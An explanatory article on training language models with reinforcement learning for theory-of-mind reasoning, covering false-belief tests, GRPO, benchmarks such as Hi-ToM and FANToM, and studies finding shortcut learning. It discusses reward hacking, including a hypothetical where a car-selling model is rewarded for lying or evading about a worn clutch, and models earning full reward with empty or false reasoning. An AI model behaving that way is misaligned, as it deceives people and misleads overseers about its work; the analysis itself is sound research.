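# Reinforcement learning for social reasoning and social interaction in language models

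## What mental-state reasoning is and how reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning for social reasoning trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, to work out what people believe and want, or to pursue a goal in conversation with them. The model writes some text, a scoring procedure gives the text a number, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reinforcement learning's early successes with language models came in summarizing texts and following instructions, with scores based on what people preferred. Developers later extended it to mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* that it was still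 an open question whether training on checked answers would also work for social reasoning.

Research since then has gone in two directions. Some groups train models on short stories followed by a question about what a character believes. Others let the model talk, bargain or play games with a simulated partner and reward it based on the outcome. Both approaches use much the same training algorithms and differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

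### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. The best-known test of it is a story about two girls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child being tested is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "in the box" has said where the marble is without accounting for Sally's belief. The test requires Sally's belief to be false, since otherwise a child could pass just by saying where the marble is. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test with dolls in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children gave the right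 answer, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children.

The order of a belief question is the number of minds nested in it. "Where is the marble?" has order zero because it involves no mind. "Where does Sally think it is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is a second-order one. Children start to pass first-order tests at around four and second-order tests one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017).

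Their own experiment used a story in which each order of reasoning gives a different answer. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. Later, when both children are gone, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. So the chocolate is in the TV stand, Murat thinks it is in the toy box, and Ayla thinks that Murat thinks it is in the drawer. Arslan and her colleagues asked 72 children aged five and six where Ayla thinks Murat will look. Only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were "toy box" and 29% were "TV stand", so most of the children who failed reasoned about what Murat thinks, but not about what Ayla thinks he thinks.

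Without the mother in the story, "toy box" would be both the chocolate's real location and the place where Murat expects it to be, so a wrong answer would not show which of the two the child had in mind. For children and machines alike, an answer is evidence about the reasoning behind it only if other reasoning would have led to a different answer.

People also use theory of mind to deceive. Around the age of four, children hiding a toy begin to choose well between helpful clues and deceptive ones such as false tracks, according to *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*. The paper links this change to first-order reasoning about what the seeker will think.

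### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the text the model writes in reply, and the policy is the model itself. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs.

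Suppose the prompt is the Sally story with its question, and the model writes four outputs. Each output has a reasoning trace, which is the text before the final answer, followed by the answer. Three outputs end with "box" and one with "basket". A small program compares each answer with the stored solution, "basket", and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens of the successful output become somewhat more likely after this prompt and the tokens of the other three somewhat less likely. The procedure then repeats with the next prompt. Lambert calls the approach extremely simple and finds it remarkable that the model also improves on questions, and in some subject areas, that the training did not include.

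How far the probabilities move depends on a number called the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than one would expect for that prompt. Lu and colleagues, like many others, compute it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, output i has the advantage

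$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean. In the Sally example the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The right answer therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The other possible groups of four work out as follows.

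| Right answers among four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The rarer result in a group is reinforced or discouraged more strongly, and this effect grows with the size of the group. A single right answer among sixteen, for example, would have an advantage of 3.87. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. However, leaving it out weakens the signal from hard questions that only one or two samples solve, and those may be the most worth learning from.

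When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, but programs add a tiny constant to the denominator and get zero.) *DAPO* (2025) proposed discarding such groups and sampling more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. In a training run on mathematics problems in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), this filter removed 60.7% of the groups. Many developers also sort their questions before training and, according to Lambert, keep those that the untrained model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A set of belief questions is therefore useful for training only while the model still gets some of them wrong.

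GRPO also limits how much the model can change. It compares each token's new probability with the probability the model gave it when writing the output, and past a certain ratio it stops rewarding further change in the same direction. *Learning to Use Tools* set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28, so once the probability of a token in a successful output had risen by 28%, further increases were not rewarded. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before training.

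The limit on the ratio comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. It computes the advantage against that prediction, so different tokens in one output can have different advantages. GRPO omits the second network, which saves memory and computation. When only the final answer earns a reward, GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage.

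Because the advantage is uniform across an output, training can reinforce faulty social reasoning. Suppose the one successful output in the Sally example confused the two girls halfway through its reasoning trace and reached "basket" by luck. The confused sentences would still get the same advantage of 1.73 as the rest of the output.

### Training on given answers instead

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training raises the probability of those answers without using sampling or rewards. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO as one equation, in which a coefficient scales each text's effect on the model's weights. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model writes the text during training, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

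SFT can therefore teach an answer that the model would never have given by itself. Reinforcement learning requires the model to produce a good output at least occasionally, and then, as Lambert puts it, turns behaviour that worked sparingly into robust behaviour. This takes more repetition than SFT, which usually goes through its data once or twice. Reinforcement learning may go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. It also lets the model learn from its mistakes by making failed outputs less likely.

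If a dataset of belief questions contains only one-word solutions, SFT trains the model to answer "basket" immediately, without reasoning. Under reinforcement learning, the model can write out who saw what before it answers. But if the reward depends only on the last word, poor reasoning that ends in the right answer is still rewarded.

### Where the reward comes from

In the example so far, a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a fixed reward if a program can confirm the answer and zero if not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games with a winner as suitable fields. Belief questions are also suitable if the story makes clear who saw what.

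A conversation has no stored solution to compare with, so developers can instead use a judge, a language model that reads an output or a whole conversation and scores it. A similar option is a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the reward model with an answer check. The answer check gives 1 if the response equals the known solution and 0 otherwise, while a reward model can assign any number to any response without a known solution. A judge can also score any response, but its score is subjective.

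In simulated conversations, the reward also depends on how the partner model reacts. This is the language model that plays the other person, and it may accept an offer, give away a secret or click "thumbs up". A program can then record the agreed price, or a judge can rate the transcript, as in the simulated social environment Sotopia. Children also get much of their social feedback from other people's reactions. Arslan and colleagues mention the small child who hides behind a curtain with both feet showing. Nobody explains the mistake, but the seeker finds the child at once.

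Each of these rewards stands in for something else the developer cares about, and training can raise the reward without achieving that goal. This is called reward hacking. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour will soon have staff who raise their count by hanging up on callers with difficult problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, treats reward hacking as a pervasive failure of this kind of training.

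Checked answers offer the best protection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* even says that RLVR can fail in only one way, through solutions that pass the check without being genuinely correct. This can easily happen with belief questions, because a blind guess between two containers has a one-in-two chance of being right, and a rule of thumb about which answer is usually correct may do much better. Training with a judge risks producing text that merely impresses the judge, and training with a partner model risks producing a tactic that works only on that partner.

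### Why social tasks are harder to reward than mathematics

The solution to an equation is correct whoever reads it, but according to Lu and colleagues, social reasoning draws on common sense that varies with the context and is "less amenable to rigid rules". A question about Sally still has one correct answer. The main difficulty arises when the model has to say something to someone and the reward depends on what happens next.

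Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on language models usually involves a single exchange, in which the prompt is fixed and the output does not affect the next prompt. In a conversation, each of the model's remarks affects what the other person says, and so changes the situation in which the model speaks next. If the only score comes at the end, a clumsy opening receives the same credit as the later apology that repaired the conversation.

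Developers also can't count on training in checkable subjects to teach social skill indirectly. Bhaskar and colleagues compared models trained mainly on mathematics with models of similar size that had learned to reason using scores from a reward model. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average on chat and creative writing. These tests measured general helpfulness and style, which are only loosely related to social skill, but the results give little reason to expect social skill as a by-product of training on mathematics.

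A deeper problem is that a model can succeed by behaving badly. For example, a model might be trained to sell a used car with a worn clutch to a simulated buyer, with a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 for none. In three of four sampled conversations, it mentions the clutch politely and at a sensible moment, and the buyer walks away. In the fourth, it says the car has no faults, and the buyer signs. GRPO gives the dishonest conversation an advantage of 1.73 and each honest one −0.58, as it did for "basket" and "box". In a simulation, the developer can subtract points for false statements, because the developer wrote the facts about the car and can compare the seller's claims with them. It is much harder to catch a seller that says nothing false but talks about the new tyres whenever the buyer asks about the clutch.

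## Training small models on belief questions with checked answers

In April 2025, Lu and colleagues trained five small models on belief questions using the kind of reinforcement learning that had worked for mathematics. They used 3,200 questions about short stories and rewarded right answers. Every model improved by a wide margin. On questions with four nested minds, which were not in the training data, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 23.83% to 85.83%. In the first version of their paper, the researchers wrote that reinforcement learning "unlocks" theory of mind in small models. For a later version, they also trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, which did about as well, and they changed the title to a question about whether such benchmarks need explicit reasoning.

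### Stories written by a program

This kind of training needs many stories whose answers are certain, so researchers generate them with programs. Lu and colleagues took most of their questions from the generator behind Hi-ToM, a benchmark from He, Wu and colleagues' *HI-TOM* (2023). The generator picks a room, an object, some containers and five characters from lists and fits them into a template. All five characters enter the room. In turn, each one moves the object to another container or leaves it alone, then goes out. A story has one to three such chapters, interspersed with irrelevant remarks, such as that someone lost a watch. In half of the stories, the characters also make false claims about where the object is, in public or in private. The program records what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and takes the answers from that record.

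In one such story, Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in the TV room, where a tomato lies in a red envelope. Ella leaves. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves. Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves the tomato to a red bucket and leaves. William moves it back to the red envelope and leaves. Afterwards, Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the blue bathtub.

Each story comes with five questions, from order zero (where is the tomato really?) to order four (where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is?). Ella last saw the tomato in the red envelope. But by Hi-ToM's conventions, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later, so after the private remark Ella thinks the tomato is in the blue bathtub, and Benjamin knows that she does. William did not hear the remark, so he thinks Benjamin thinks Ella still thinks the tomato is in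 the envelope. Gracie did not hear it either and expects William to think this, so the fourth-order answer is the red envelope.

The red envelope is also where the tomato really is, so a model could get this question right by reporting the tomato's location and ignoring what the four characters believe. The story of Murat's chocolate avoided this problem because each order of belief had a different answer.

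He et al. attached a list of four assumptions to every story, including one about whom a listener believes. Lu et al. kept only two in training: characters see everything until they leave, and they can infer each other's beliefs only if they have shared a room or talked. Their models therefore had to learn from the rewards whom a listener believes.

The other 1,200 training questions came from ExploreToM. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds its stories with a small programming language of actions, such as entering a room, salting an apple or telling someone a piece of news. Each action has rules for what it changes in the world and in each character's beliefs. Characters can also watch in secret, and so know something without the others realising it. A search algorithm extends the stories a few actions at a time and favours those on which a chosen language model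 gives the most wrong answers. A language model can then turn the bare list of actions into prose. A person checked the stored answers and found 99 of 100 right for the bare stories and 89 of 100 for the prose versions.

Sclar and colleagues had good reason to search for stories instead of drawing them at random, because in at least 78% of random stories made from simple moves, the characters' beliefs never diverged on anything the program could generate a question about. A model can answer every question about such a story by tracking only the object. ExploreToM's answers are unbalanced, though, with "yes" correct for 22% of its questions and "no" for only 4%. Lu and colleagues left the yes/no questions out of training after early runs showed that this imbalance kept the models from learning to reason correctly.

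They also tested their models on ToMi, an older dataset they had not used in training. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) introduced it in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* because a few rules that never mention the characters could correctly answer every question in its predecessor. The predecessor's stories followed fixed templates, so the place where someone would look for an object was usually the last place mentioned before the last "exited". ToMi's generator shuffles the order of moves and exits, adds a character irrelevant to the plot, and chooses at random whose belief to ask about. Le and colleagues then kept generating stories until true beliefs, false beliefs and false beliefs about beliefs were equally common. The old rules still answered 77.5% of ToMi's questions correctly, but they answered all six questions correctly for only 36.5% of the stories.

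### The reward and the training run

The model was instructed to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program added 1 point if the format was correct and subtracted 1 if it wasn't. It added 2 more points if the answer matched the stored one and subtracted 2 if it didn't. A badly formatted output also counted as a wrong answer, so the total was 3 for a correctly formatted right answer, −1 for a correctly formatted wrong answer, and −3 for a bad format.

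The format reward makes a difference only while the model still gets the tags wrong. If all outputs in a group have the right format, the only possible rewards are 3 and −1, and GRPO's formula gives these the same advantages as 1 and 0. Suppose instead that one of four outputs is right, two are wrong and one has a bad format. The rewards 3, −1, −1 and −3 have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.18, which gives advantages of 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Training then discourages the bad format five times as strongly as a wrong answer in the right format. The program checks only that the tags are there, so any text between them passes the format check.

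The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (0.5B to 7B), plus 7B-1M, a 7B variant for very long texts. At each training step, the model generated sixteen outputs for each of eight questions. Training lasted 800 steps, which covered the full set of questions twice and produced about 100,000 outputs. The 7B-1M model took about 12 hours to train on four graphics processors, which is little computation by the field's standards.

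Lu and colleagues generated 600 Hi-ToM questions of each order and reserved all the fourth-order ones for testing. They trained the models on 2,000 of the remaining questions, which involved at most three levels of nested belief.

### Higher scores, and an odd pattern in them

The following table gives the percentage of right answers before and after reinforcement learning. Hi-ToM is the original benchmark, which mixes all five orders.

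| Model | Fourth order, before | Fourth order, after | Hi-ToM, before | Hi-ToM, after | ToMi, before | ToMi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.83 | 85.83 | 30.33 | 70.83 | 29.38 | 54.25 |
| 1.5B | 25.17 | 89.33 | 40.67 | 79.17 | 54.12 | 75.89 |
| 3B | 27.50 | 88.17 | 39.17 | 81.17 | 47.78 | 80.18 |
| 7B | 28.83 | 82.83 | 52.17 | 83.33 | 54.65 | 73.99 |
| 7B-1M | 17.83 | 94.50 | 40.67 | 84.50 | 54.85 | 81.08 |

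GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, two far larger models from 2024, scored 46.17% and 58.67% on the fourth-order questions, so even the 0.5B model beat them. That comparison is now dated, and it favoured the small models because they had trained on stories from the same generator. Lu and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported Hi-ToM scores of 74.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 54.9% for DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025.

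Models' scores before training depend on how the questions are asked. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), the untrained 7B model scored 40.7% on Hi-ToM when choosing among 15 options. It scored 60.6%, still without training, when the prompt included up to four solved questions from the same group of stories. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from familiarity with this type of question.

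After training, four of the five models did better on the fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, which includes many easier questions. For the 0.5B model, the difference is 15 percentage points. This is odd because a model that worked through the nested beliefs one by one would have another chance to make a mistake with each additional mind, and before training, the fourth-order questions were harder for all five models. A rule that skips the minds in between would avoid this problem, and Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a simple rule of this kind that answers 95% of Hi-ToM correctly.

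The results on ToMi are also less impressive than they look. Only the 3B and 7B-1M models exceeded the 77.5% that Le and colleagues obtained with rules that ignore the characters. The comparison is rough because the dataset may have changed since 2019. Still, a score of about 80% on ToMi is weak evidence that a model keeps track of anyone's beliefs.

### Reasoning collapse

During training, responses from the models with up to three billion parameters got shorter and shorter. By the end, the 1.5B model's responses on Hi-ToM were 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy had nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. The 7B-1M model's responses stayed the same length, while the ordinary 7B model's responses grew for the first 300 steps and then got shorter again.

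On the tomato story, for example, the trained 0.5B model filled the space for its reasoning with the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions, and then gave the right answer. Such an output earns the full 3 points in training. The 1.5B model wrote one sentence, which no longer mentioned William or Benjamin, and gave the wrong answer. The 3B model reached the right answer from the false claim that the tomato was still in the red envelope when Benjamin last saw it, although Mila had moved it by then.

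The 7B-1M model did much better. It listed who moved the tomato and who had already left, and it noted that Benjamin's private remark does not affect what the others believe. Lu and colleagues see this as systematic belief tracking, which seems a little generous. The trace establishes what Ella thought when she left the room, and its last sentence just adds the other three names in front of that belief. It never works out what Benjamin thinks Ella thinks, the one step where the private remark would have made a difference.

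Longer traces can also go wrong in ways that short ones don't. In a ToMi story, Ava leaves the dining room for the study, and then Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle. When asked where Emily thinks Ava will search for the pumpkin, the 7B-1M model reversed the order of these two events and answered "bottle". The 3B model correctly answered "basket", even though it falsely claimed that the story didn't mention anyone moving the pumpkin.

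The collapse is not surprising, because the reward gives no credit for reasoning. The training formula may also favour short answers once most answers are right. In the version of GRPO that Lu and colleagues used, each output's contribution is divided by its length, so a token in a correct 30-token answer gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 300-token answer. But the 7B-1M model was trained with the same formula and did not collapse, so other factors must be involved. Lu and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity for the full logic of the task and instead learn a simpler rule that gives the same answers.

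A short trace does not prove that a model uses such a rule. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) used GRPO to train models to write concise if–then rules connecting what a character perceives, believes and does. This raised average accuracy by 7.2% over GRPO with free-form reasoning and used fewer tokens. Longer reasoning does not always help, either. Gong and colleagues found that o3's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. The small models' traces are suspicious mainly because they are empty or false even when the answer is right.

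### Do the traces contain the reasoning?

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the traces, separately from the answers, for logical coherence and agreement with the story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 7B-1M model's traces improved from 0.515 to 0.717 and the 3B model's from 0.423 to 0.598. DeepSeek-v3's traces received the highest rating, 0.826, but it answered only 58.67% of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 88.17% for the trained 3B model, so the quality of the 3B model's written reasoning does not explain its accuracy.

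Another test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that correctly answered 30.5% of the fourth-order questions on its own. Lu and colleagues gave it each question again with the trace a trained model had written for that question, then repeated the test with the trace's concluding statement removed.

| Traces from | Full trace | Without the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7B-1M | 91.83% | 77.33% |
| 3B | 76.17% | 55.83% |

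The 91.83% score is not very informative by itself, because a full trace ends with the answer and GPT-4o-mini only had to copy it. The 77.33% score is more informative, because those traces had their conclusions removed. They still helped a model that otherwise failed most of these questions, so they must contain something relevant to the answer.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what GPT-4o-mini took from the traces. Removing a trace's conclusion does not remove every mention of the answer. In the 7B-1M model's trace for the tomato story, the text before the last sentence mentions the red envelope five times, the blue bathtub three times and the red bucket once. GPT-4o-mini may have used the orderly account of who saw what to work out the nested beliefs, or it may have picked the container mentioned most often. The test also does not show that the 7B-1M model needed its own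 trace, since the model could have found the answer by a shortcut and written a plausible account around it. A more direct test would be to alter a fact in the middle of the trace and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

### The same scores from supervised fine-tuning

The later version of the paper added models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the stored answers, which are mostly single words or short phrases. Across five models and five tests, SFT scored higher than reinforcement learning in 18 of 25 comparisons. On Hi-ToM it scored higher for every model, with 86.5% against 84.5% for 7B-1M. On the fourth-order questions, where one might expect explicit reasoning to help most, the 7B model scored 94% after SFT and 82.83% after reinforcement learning.

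With only 800 training examples, the 0.5B model reached 80.33% on the fourth-order questions. The 7B-1M model scored 86.33% on these questions after SFT on 800 examples, 64.67% after 1,600 and 93.67% after 3,200. More data should not make a model that much worse and then better again, so chance probably plays a large part in single runs, and small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

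Reinforcement learning lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, by at most 2.8 percentage points, and the 7B-1M model still solved 90.83%. After SFT, scores fell close to zero. Fine-tuning on belief questions does not always do this much damage. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B model on 79,700 examples from ExploreToM, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 69% to 67%. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but usually has to write out intermediate steps to solve an arithmetic problem. A model that has learned to answer immediately would fail at arithmetic even if it had forgotten none of it. Differences in the training settings could also contribute.

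Lu and colleagues think the success of SFT casts doubt on the benchmarks. If a model can reach the same scores without writing any reasoning, high scores don't show that it reasons explicitly about minds. They suspect that stories generated from templates contain patterns that link surface features to answers. Rewriting the stories in livelier prose would not remove these patterns, since the plot stays the same. Alternatively, they suggest, models may acquire some social reasoning during pretraining, and fine-tuning only brings it out.

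A model can also compute things that it never writes down, so the 0.5B model's empty trace could reflect a shortcut or, at least in principle, unwritten belief tracking. Testing on stories from the same generator is a poor way to distinguish the two, because a shortcut that works in training will usually work in the test as well. Stories from other sources make a better test, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that the skill small models gain from this training does not carry over to other datasets.

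## Whether the trained skill carries over to new stories and question forms

Earlier work had improved a model's mathematics by training it on logic puzzles. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (July 2025), Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam of New York University Abu Dhabi asked whether training on belief questions would carry over similarly. They trained one model on seven mixes of belief datasets and tested each version on stories and question forms that were not in its training data.

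### Conversations with someone missing

The training data came from Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. For *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, write 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go. In one of them, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and nobody mentions the breed again, so a reader of the transcript knows the breed but Kailey doesn't. The researchers preferred conversations to stories because narrators often reveal what a character missed, with remarks such as "Carlos did not see this".

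Each fact that someone missed is the basis for six forms of question. Two ask what breed Kailey thinks Linda's dog is, one to be answered in the model's own words and the other by choosing between two answers. Two ask for a list, either of everyone who could answer the question "What breed is Linda's dog?" or of everyone who knows that Linda has a golden retriever. The last two replace each list with yes-or-no questions about each person. The right answers to all six depend on who heard the information. A list counts as right only if it names everyone who knows and nobody else. In the questions about Kailey's belief, the wrong answer is written to share more words with the transcript than the right one, so a model that matches words will choose wrongly.

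Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers one form of a question correctly but fails another that needs the same reasoning. After they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL on part of the dataset, it matched people on individual question forms. But it answered all the forms correctly for the same piece of information only 53.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for people.

### Seven training mixes

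Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset alone, on each pair, and on all three together. Each dataset contributed 900 questions for training and 300 for testing. They left Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions out of training. They took only the questions with two possible answers from FANToM, and added some in which the character does know the fact, so that the model couldn't succeed by always answering that the character doesn't know it.

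An output earned 0.1 for the right format and 1 more for the right answer. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but compares each output's reward with rewards across the whole batch, instead of only those for the same question. A question that the model always gets right therefore still has some effect on training, as long as the model does worse on other questions in the batch. The researchers trained the model for ten passes through the data and kept the version that scored best on held-out validation questions from the training datasets.

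The main test of transfer used OpenToM, a set of stories written by a language model, in which one character moves another's belongings. Some questions are about where a character thinks an object is. Others require a further step, such as working out how full or how accessible a character thinks a container is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | ExploreToM | FANToM, two options | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
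|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 20.5 | 40.6 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| None, prompted to reason | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | 93.0 | 71.7 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2 | 24.0 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0 | 91.0 | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
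| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

The trained models write out their reasoning, so they should be compared with the untrained model when it is prompted to reason. On OpenToM, the untrained model prompted this way scored 59.2%, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. With about 600 questions, chance alone can move a score of this size by up to four percentage points in either direction, so none of the seven results clearly differs from the untrained model's. A model of this size can score much higher on OpenToM. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on OpenToM itself, it reached 89% on their selection of questions.

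Training on one dataset sometimes made the model worse at another. After training on ExploreToM, it answered 14.5% of the two-option FANToM questions correctly, down from 27.0%. Throughout training, accuracy kept rising on the datasets in the training mix but stayed flat on the others, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

### The same conversations with a different question

FANToM shows the largest gain in the table, from 20.5% to over 90%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the untrained model probably preferred the wrong one, as the shared words were meant to ensure. A model could improve greatly just by reversing that preference, which is much simpler than tracking who heard what. The added questions about characters who do know the fact should have lowered the score of a model that always reversed it, but they can't rule out a more selective rule of the same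 sort.

The list questions are a good check because they use the same kind of conversation and depend on the same knowledge. The model trained on FANToM alone got 40.9% of them right, slightly less than the 43.0% before training. The model trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, with no FANToM conversations, did best at 45.9%.

Scoring a list as all or nothing should have made progress easy to see. If a conversation has four participants and the model judges each correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 43% of the lists right. Raising its accuracy per person to 85% would increase that to 52%. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned a rigid link from one type of context and question to an answer, and not a representation of the characters' knowledge that it could use for other purposes. Trouble producing lists could also explain the result, but the untrained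 model already handled the format about as well.

### Deeper questions became easier

On Hi-ToM, the model trained on first- to third-order questions scored 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order, although its training included no fourth-order questions. Before training, its accuracy mostly fell as the order rose. To find out why the trend reversed, Sarangi and Salam trained six more versions, again with 900 questions each, on other sets of orders.

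| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Second | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Third | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Fourth | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First and second | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| First to fourth | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

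As with Lu and colleagues' models, accuracy that rises with the number of steps is odd for a model that reasons recursively, one mind at a time. If each step succeeded 73.3% of the time, independently of the others, four in a row would succeed only 29% of the time, but the trained model scored 94.2%. Even if the steps aren't independent, it is hard to see how adding more could make the whole chain more reliable.

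Training on fourth-order questions alone cut first-order accuracy from 65.8% to 35.0%. Someone who can work out what Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks should easily work out what Ella thinks. A model that gains the first ability while losing the second has probably learned something other than how to reason about beliefs.

A model could answer many Hi-ToM questions correctly while ignoring the names in them. Take a one-chapter story with no private remarks, in which five characters leave the room one after another. By the dataset's conventions, if the question names the first character to leave, the right answer is where the object was when that character left. Now consider a rule that always gives this location, whichever characters the question names. If those characters are chosen at random, they include the first to leave one time in five for a first-order question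 and four times in five for a fourth-order question. The rule is therefore right at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time from the first order to the fourth. It is right somewhat more often than that because the object may still have been in the same place when the first of the named characters left.

The model trained on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. A rule that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs produces a curve of the same shape. This doesn't prove that the model used the rule, and many Hi-ToM stories are more complicated. But the rule would also explain why including first-order questions in training kept first-order accuracy up, since it usually fails on those questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that is consistent with this explanation, finding that only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on a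 separate event for each of the four minds.

One row of the table looks more like ordinary learning. After training on first- and second-order questions together, accuracy fell gradually with order but was still about 30 to 40 points higher on third- and fourth-order questions than before training. The model may have learned a modest form of recursion, or a better rule about who left when. Such a rule can be correct for every story of this type and still be useless for conversations in which nobody leaves.

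### What one model and 900 questions can show

The title of the paper is broader than its evidence. Sarangi and Salam trained only one model, with seven billion parameters, so their results don't show whether a larger model would have learned a more general skill from the same questions, or whether other small models would have failed in the same way. A later study of if–then rules, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, included a model with 14 billion parameters, but tested it on the datasets its training questions came from.

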